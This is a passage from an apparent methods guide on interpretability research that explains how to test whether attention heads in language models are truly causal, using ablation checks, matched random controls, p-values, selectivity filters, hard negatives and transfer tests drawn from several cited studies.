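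Testing heads in pairs is not always enough either. In exhaustive tests by He and colleagues, it took three S-inhibition heads together to switch the answer reliably. The table lists signs that a researcher should score heads together.

| Sign | Heads to score together |
|---|---|
| Noising and denoising give a head very different scores | The head and others that do the same job |
| Removing the top-ranked heads barely changes the answer | The top-ranked heads and each remaining head in turn |
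| Several heads with small effects feed the same later heads | All the heads that feed them |
| The effect of removing a group differs from the sum of its single effects | Pairs within the group, then larger sets |

Causal head gating and edge pruning don't require choosing groups in advance, but a head can still score low in a single run if that run happens to keep its substitute instead.

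## Which tests separate causal heads from distractors?

A high score doesn't show whether a head is causal or a distractor, so the top-ranked heads are only candidates for further tests. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang applied several of these tests to one model and one task, and nearly every test changed the conclusion.

Huang studied GPT-2 small on a copying task. Each prompt contained four unrelated words, a full stop and the first three words again, so the correct continuation was the fourth word. Huang used 100 prompts to choose heads and another 100 to test them.

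### Checking what the ablation removes

Huang audited existing ablation code and found that it didn't remove individual heads. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers. The layer joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies it by the output projection, which gives the 768 numbers that go into the residual stream. The code zeroed 64 of these final numbers, each of which can contain contributions from all 12 heads. To remove one head, it needed to zero that head's 64 numbers before the projection.

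For example, in a layer with two heads and a residual stream of two numbers, head 0 might write (3, 1) and head 1 might write (−1, 2), for a total of (2, 3). Removing head 0 should leave (−1, 2). The faulty method instead zeroes the first number of the total and leaves (0, 3), which still includes the 1 from head 0 and has lost the −1 from head 1.

Across the 144 heads, the faulty and correct effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. Two random sets of five would also share no head about 84% of the time, so the faulty ranking was about as useful as a random one. The two methods' results differed just as much in DistilGPT2, a smaller, six-layer relative of the model.

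This kind of error is easy to miss because the faulty code still ranks some heads at the top. Huang therefore wrote automatic tests that run before the analysis. They check that the ablation changes only the chosen head's numbers and that the model's output returns to normal afterwards.

### Choosing a measure that can change

Accuracy was a poor measure of ablation damage. GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly, but none of the addition problems that Huang used as a comparison task. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so no ablation could appear to harm addition, and any head whose ablation harmed copying would look specific to copying.

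When accuracy is near 100%, it can detect a large drop in the correct word's log-probability but may miss a moderate one. That log-probability averaged −0.83 nats on the copying task, a probability of about 44%. A drop of 0.412 nats, the average for the heads Huang later selected, would lower the probability to 29%. The correct word could still be the most probable one, in which case accuracy wouldn't change.

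Log-probability avoids this problem, but it can reach a ceiling too. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, two of the five models gave the right answer an average log-probability of about −0.0001, or a probability of 99.99%. If the right answer had a single rival, a fall of 3 in the logit difference between them would lower the log-probability by only 0.002.

Log-probability is also hard to interpret on a task the model can't do. Huang's addition answers averaged −7.44 nats, a probability of about 0.06%. Damage to addition therefore means an answer the model never gives became even less likely. A comparison task the model can do would be more informative.

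### Building matched controls

With the corrected ablation, the top five heads on the first 100 prompts were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. Huang measured their effects again on the other 100 prompts, because the largest of many noisy estimates are usually too large. If no head had any effect and each estimate had a standard error of 0.05 nats, the top five of 144 would still average about 0.11 nats on the first 100 prompts, but about zero on the other 100.

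Huang then compared the selected heads with two matched controls. For the random control, Huang drew five of the 144 heads at random, averaged their effects and repeated this 1,000 times. The layer-matched control also used 1,000 draws, each with three heads from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11, like the selected set. No draw included a selected head or the same head twice.

| Heads | Mean effect, in nats | Range of the middle 90% of draws |
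|---|---|---|
| Selected | 0.412 | |
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Layer-matched | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

These controls required no extra runs of the model, because Huang had already measured each head's effect separately. For the same reason, they don't test the effect of removing all five heads together.

A researcher can also match the controls on other properties. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) studies a frozen Gemma 4 31B on data unlike its training text. Ablating head 26.28 did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating controls with outputs of similar size. When the controls instead had output projection weights of similar size, the ratio fell to 1.2. Much of the head's apparent importance may come from the size of these weights. But a head may have large output weights because it does important work, so matching on them can hide a real effect.

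Xu also tests the effect of removing every head in the selected heads' layers. If removing only a few selected heads hurts performance nearly as much, those heads probably account for most of what attention in those layers contributes to the task.

### Calculating a Monte Carlo p-value

The p-value shows how often a control set does as well as the selected set:

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

Here $B$ is the number of control sets and $k$ is the number of those sets with an effect at least as large as the selected set's. None of Huang's 1,000 sets reached 0.412 nats with either kind of control, so $p = 1/1001$, or about 0.001.

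The added 1 counts the selected set as one of the possible draws. Without it, the p-value here would be zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that the true value can't be zero, because a complete list of the possibilities would include the original result.

With $B$ control sets, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 sets and 0.004 for 250. A researcher who tests several sets of heads needs more control sets, because correcting for multiple tests raises the p-values. A single control set is nearly useless when scores vary widely between controls. For example, Kadir and Sonntag steered random sets of visual heads and got scores from −0.34 to 0.84.

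For a single head, the number of distinct controls may limit how small the p-value can be. Head 8.3, which may be missing from the IOI list, shares its layer with two listed heads and nine others. If it had a larger effect than all nine, the p-value would be 1/10. Drawing from the same nine heads 1,000 times would appear to give 0.001, but the p-value formula is exact only under certain conditions. According to *Exact testing with random permutations*, one way to meet them is to make every draw different and exclude the original. Adding the unlisted heads of layers 7 and 9 would give 27 controls and a minimum p-value of 0.036, but the controls would match head 8.3 less closely.

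Huang's p-value of 0.001 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Huang chose the heads for their large ablation effects, and the ranking was almost the same on both halves of the data. The top five heads in such a stable ranking will nearly always beat random sets on new prompts. The comparison is a harder test when the researcher chose the heads by attention or another score that involves no intervention.

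A stricter control repeats the whole search for heads. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) searched for heads that make a model's answer depend on how often two symbols occur in a prompt. For one type of prompt, they reran the search 99 times with the labels of the paired prompts reassigned. This gave a p-value of 0.01, the lowest that 99 repetitions allow. The test accounts for the fact that a search can find a strong-looking set of heads in data with no real pattern, but it requires 99 additional searches.

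### Testing whether the effect is specific

Huang's selected heads clearly affected copying, but it was unclear whether they were specific to it. About 77 of the 1,000 random sets had a difference between copying and addition at least as large as the selected heads' 0.139 nats (p = 0.078). Huang then ran the experiment once more with 500 examples per task, having committed to report the result whatever it was. The selected heads still affected copying more than both kinds of control did (p = 0.001), but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

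The rank correlation of 0.974 between the two halves of the copying data cannot distinguish heads specific to copying from heads that every task needs, because either kind would rank high on both halves.

In DistilGPT2, the same procedure selected five heads whose effects differed by 0.492 nats between the tasks, with a p-value of 0.001. The procedure can therefore detect specificity when the difference is large. But Huang used only one comparison task, and neither model could perform that task.

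### Selectivity filters

A selectivity filter compares tasks for each head separately. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues gave models a record with a website's name and its IP address (the number that identifies it on the internet) and asked for one of the two. They measured the damage $\Delta$ from zeroing each head on this task and on three comparison tasks, and kept only heads with positive selectivity:

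$$\text{Sel}(h) = \Delta_{\text{retrieval}} - \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\Delta_{\text{category}} + \Delta_{\text{vocabulary}} + \Delta_{\text{arithmetic}}\right)$$

The category and vocabulary tasks use the same record with different questions. The category question is whether the website is harmless or malicious, and the vocabulary question is what "IP" stands for. The arithmetic task has no record.

Averaging the effects on the comparison tasks makes this filter lenient. Suppose removing a head worsens performance by 0.5 nats on retrieval, 1.2 on the category question and 0 on the other two comparison tasks. Its selectivity is $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$, so it passes, even though it matters more for the category question. Philip Quirke, in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, subtracts the largest comparison effect instead of the average. This head would then score −0.7 and fail.

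A selectivity filter can remove only heads that matter for the comparison tasks. None of the three tasks here requires copying an item from the record, so a head that copies any kind of item could pass. The selected heads may therefore be general retrieval heads, which would fit later results. When the researchers patched these heads' outputs into a prompt with an unrelated question, the patch could also recover two other kinds of data, a hardware address and the time for which a record stays valid. Classifiers trained on the heads' outputs also flagged a question about a flight's gate number as network retrieval in four of the five models.

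*Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, by Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, found a similar lack of specificity. They ranked retrieval heads for each of eight tasks that involved extracting facts from company filings. Ablating the top heads for one task also reduced the same model's performance on the others.

### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a prompt that closely resembles the task but lacks the feature under study. The vocabulary question is a hard negative because it includes the record and the term "IP" but doesn't ask for an address. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues rejected heads whose outputs on this question often led a simple classifier to report retrieval, which left between one and nine heads per model.

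Classifiers trained on the original 20 heads and classifiers trained on the heads left after filtering both had an AUROC of 1.000 on new prompts from the same source, so this test showed no benefit from filtering. A second test used retrieval questions with no record to retrieve from. The classifiers trained on the original heads flagged all of these questions in all five models. After filtering, the share flagged fell to zero in the three Qwen models but stayed at 100% in the two Gemma models. The first test could not reveal that the classifiers were responding to the wording of the question, because it contained no retrieval questions without a record.

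This filter is observational and can't show whether a head takes part in retrieval, so the researchers also patched the remaining heads' outputs from retrieval prompts into category prompts. This made the requested address or website name more likely in all five models, by 0.18 to 9.35 nats, and always by more than patching the same number of random heads did.

A useful hard negative for IOI is "When Mary and John went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". The next word should still be a name, but no name occurs twice. A head that only prepares the model to output a name should matter about as much here as on the normal prompt, while a head that detects repeated names should matter much less.

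### Testing whether a head carries the computation

A head can pass all these tests without carrying the information that a researcher attributes to it. Quirke separates four kinds of evidence:

| Test | Method | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Zero the head | The behaviour depends on the head |
| Decodability | Train a classifier on the head's output | The output contains information about the task |
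| Reversal | Zero the head, then restore its normal output at some positions | The head's output at those positions repairs the damage |
| Transfer | Copy the output into a prompt that asks for a different operation | The output can change which operation the model performs |

Quirke tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating the five heads selected for time questions worsened performance by 1.875 nats on those questions and by at most 0.486 on any other kind. Restoring the leading head's output throughout the prompt reversed 82% of the damage from removing that head, but restoring it only in the answer reversed 6%. The head therefore seemed to help the model process the question.

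Quirke then copied the head's output from a question about adding hours into a matched question about subtracting them. The log-probability of the first question's answer rose by 1.209 nats. It rose more, by 1.338 nats, in a control where both questions asked for the same operation, so the head was probably carrying general information about the first prompt rather than the instruction to add.

A same-answer control helps distinguish heads that carry an operation from heads that carry its answer. Suppose the model has to solve "8 − 2", and a researcher patches in a head's output from "8 + 2". If "10" becomes more likely, the head may have carried either the instruction to add or the answer 10. The researcher then patches from "5 × 2" instead, which has the same answer but a different operation. If this makes "10" just as likely, the first result is not evidence that the head carries addition.

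Six heads and two groups of five heads passed the first three tests, but none cleanly transferred the computation in the transfer test. Some had almost no effect, some moved the model away from the expected answer, and the rest had effects similar to those of the controls.

### What a failed transfer shows

If patching a head doesn't change the operation, we have no evidence that its output is a reusable instruction to add or subtract. The head can still be causal, since removing it hurt the model's performance. It might keep track of the numbers, maintain the context or supply one of several signals that have to change together.

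A failed transfer also does not show that the model has no reusable instruction. Quirke used two positive controls to check whether the method could find one. In the first, adding a known task vector to Qwen's residual stream raised success on an ambiguous prompt from 26.7% to 80.0%, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. In the second, Quirke trained a small model to add and subtract, using three random initializations. In one run, the model developed a compact signal for the operation, and changing that signal made the model follow the new operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control.

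Both controls changed the residual stream rather than single heads, and neither overrode an explicit instruction in a full-sized model. The heads' outputs may therefore still contain a portable signal that this test can't detect. The signal could also be in the MLP blocks or spread over more heads.

Transfer does succeed in some models. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) patched one early attention route in three ten-layer transformers with information from a donor prompt. The models gave the donor's answer 67.6% of the time on average. When the study patched the whole route, the answer changed only if the donor differed in the one of three variables that the route was supposed to carry. This is good evidence that the route carries that variable.

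An easier transfer test tries the selected heads on another form of the task. Li and colleagues chose eight heads in Pythia-410M using only prompts made of symbols, then tested them on sets of 16 short reports, each saying, for example, that an item was open or closed. The model had to say whether more reports supported one state than the other. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for layer-matched random heads and 15.2 for heads chosen using the reports. The eight heads therefore matter beyond the original prompts, but they may help produce the answer rather than weigh the evidence, since both tasks used "yes" and "no" as answers.

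### An order for the tests

The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. A researcher making a modest claim can stop early. For example, showing that a head affects a behaviour doesn't require the transfer test.

1. Screen all heads with a cheap score. This removes no particular kind of distractor, so the shortlist should be long. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts.

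2. Verify the shortlist by intervention. Exact patching or ablation exposes bystanders. Comparing zero with mean ablation exposes heads whose removal does damage only because zero is an unnatural value, and changing how the prompts differ exposes heads that respond to an irrelevant difference. Testing 30 heads on 100 prompts with two replacements takes 6,000 forward passes, plus the runs that record the normal outputs.

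3. Report the consistency rate and the effect size together. A minimum effect, set in advance, removes heads with tiny effects that always have the same sign. This step needs no new runs if the researcher saved the result for each prompt.

4. Repeat the measurement on held-out prompts. This removes heads that ranked high by chance. New templates also expose heads that depend on one way of phrasing the task. For 30 heads and 100 new prompts, one kind of replacement takes another 3,000 passes.

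5. Compare the heads with matched controls. This removes heads that do no more damage than others in the same layers. Measuring all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 100 prompts takes 14,400 passes, after which the control draws are free. Huang's main analysis, including the comparison task, took 199 seconds on a personal computer without a separate graphics processor.

6. Test other tasks, including hard negatives. This removes heads that every task needs and heads that respond only to vocabulary or format. The researcher has to write the prompts and measure the heads again on each task. Quirke's screen of all heads on six kinds of prompt took two to three hours per model on an A100 graphics processor.

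7. Ablate the remaining heads as a group, then leave out one or more at a time. This identifies heads that add nothing to the group's effect, although redundant heads can look the same until the researcher removes them together. Five heads have 31 possible subsets. Group controls need their own runs, so 250 control groups on 100 prompts take 25,000 passes. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) offers a related test for connections, which compares the effect of removing each one with the effect of removing a random connection added to the circuit.

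8. Test transfer if the claim is that a head carries particular information. This exposes heads that only maintain the context or promote an answer. The researcher has to write matched prompts and controls for the same operation and the same answer. In Quirke's study, the runs took one to two hours on an A100 for each model and kind of prompt.
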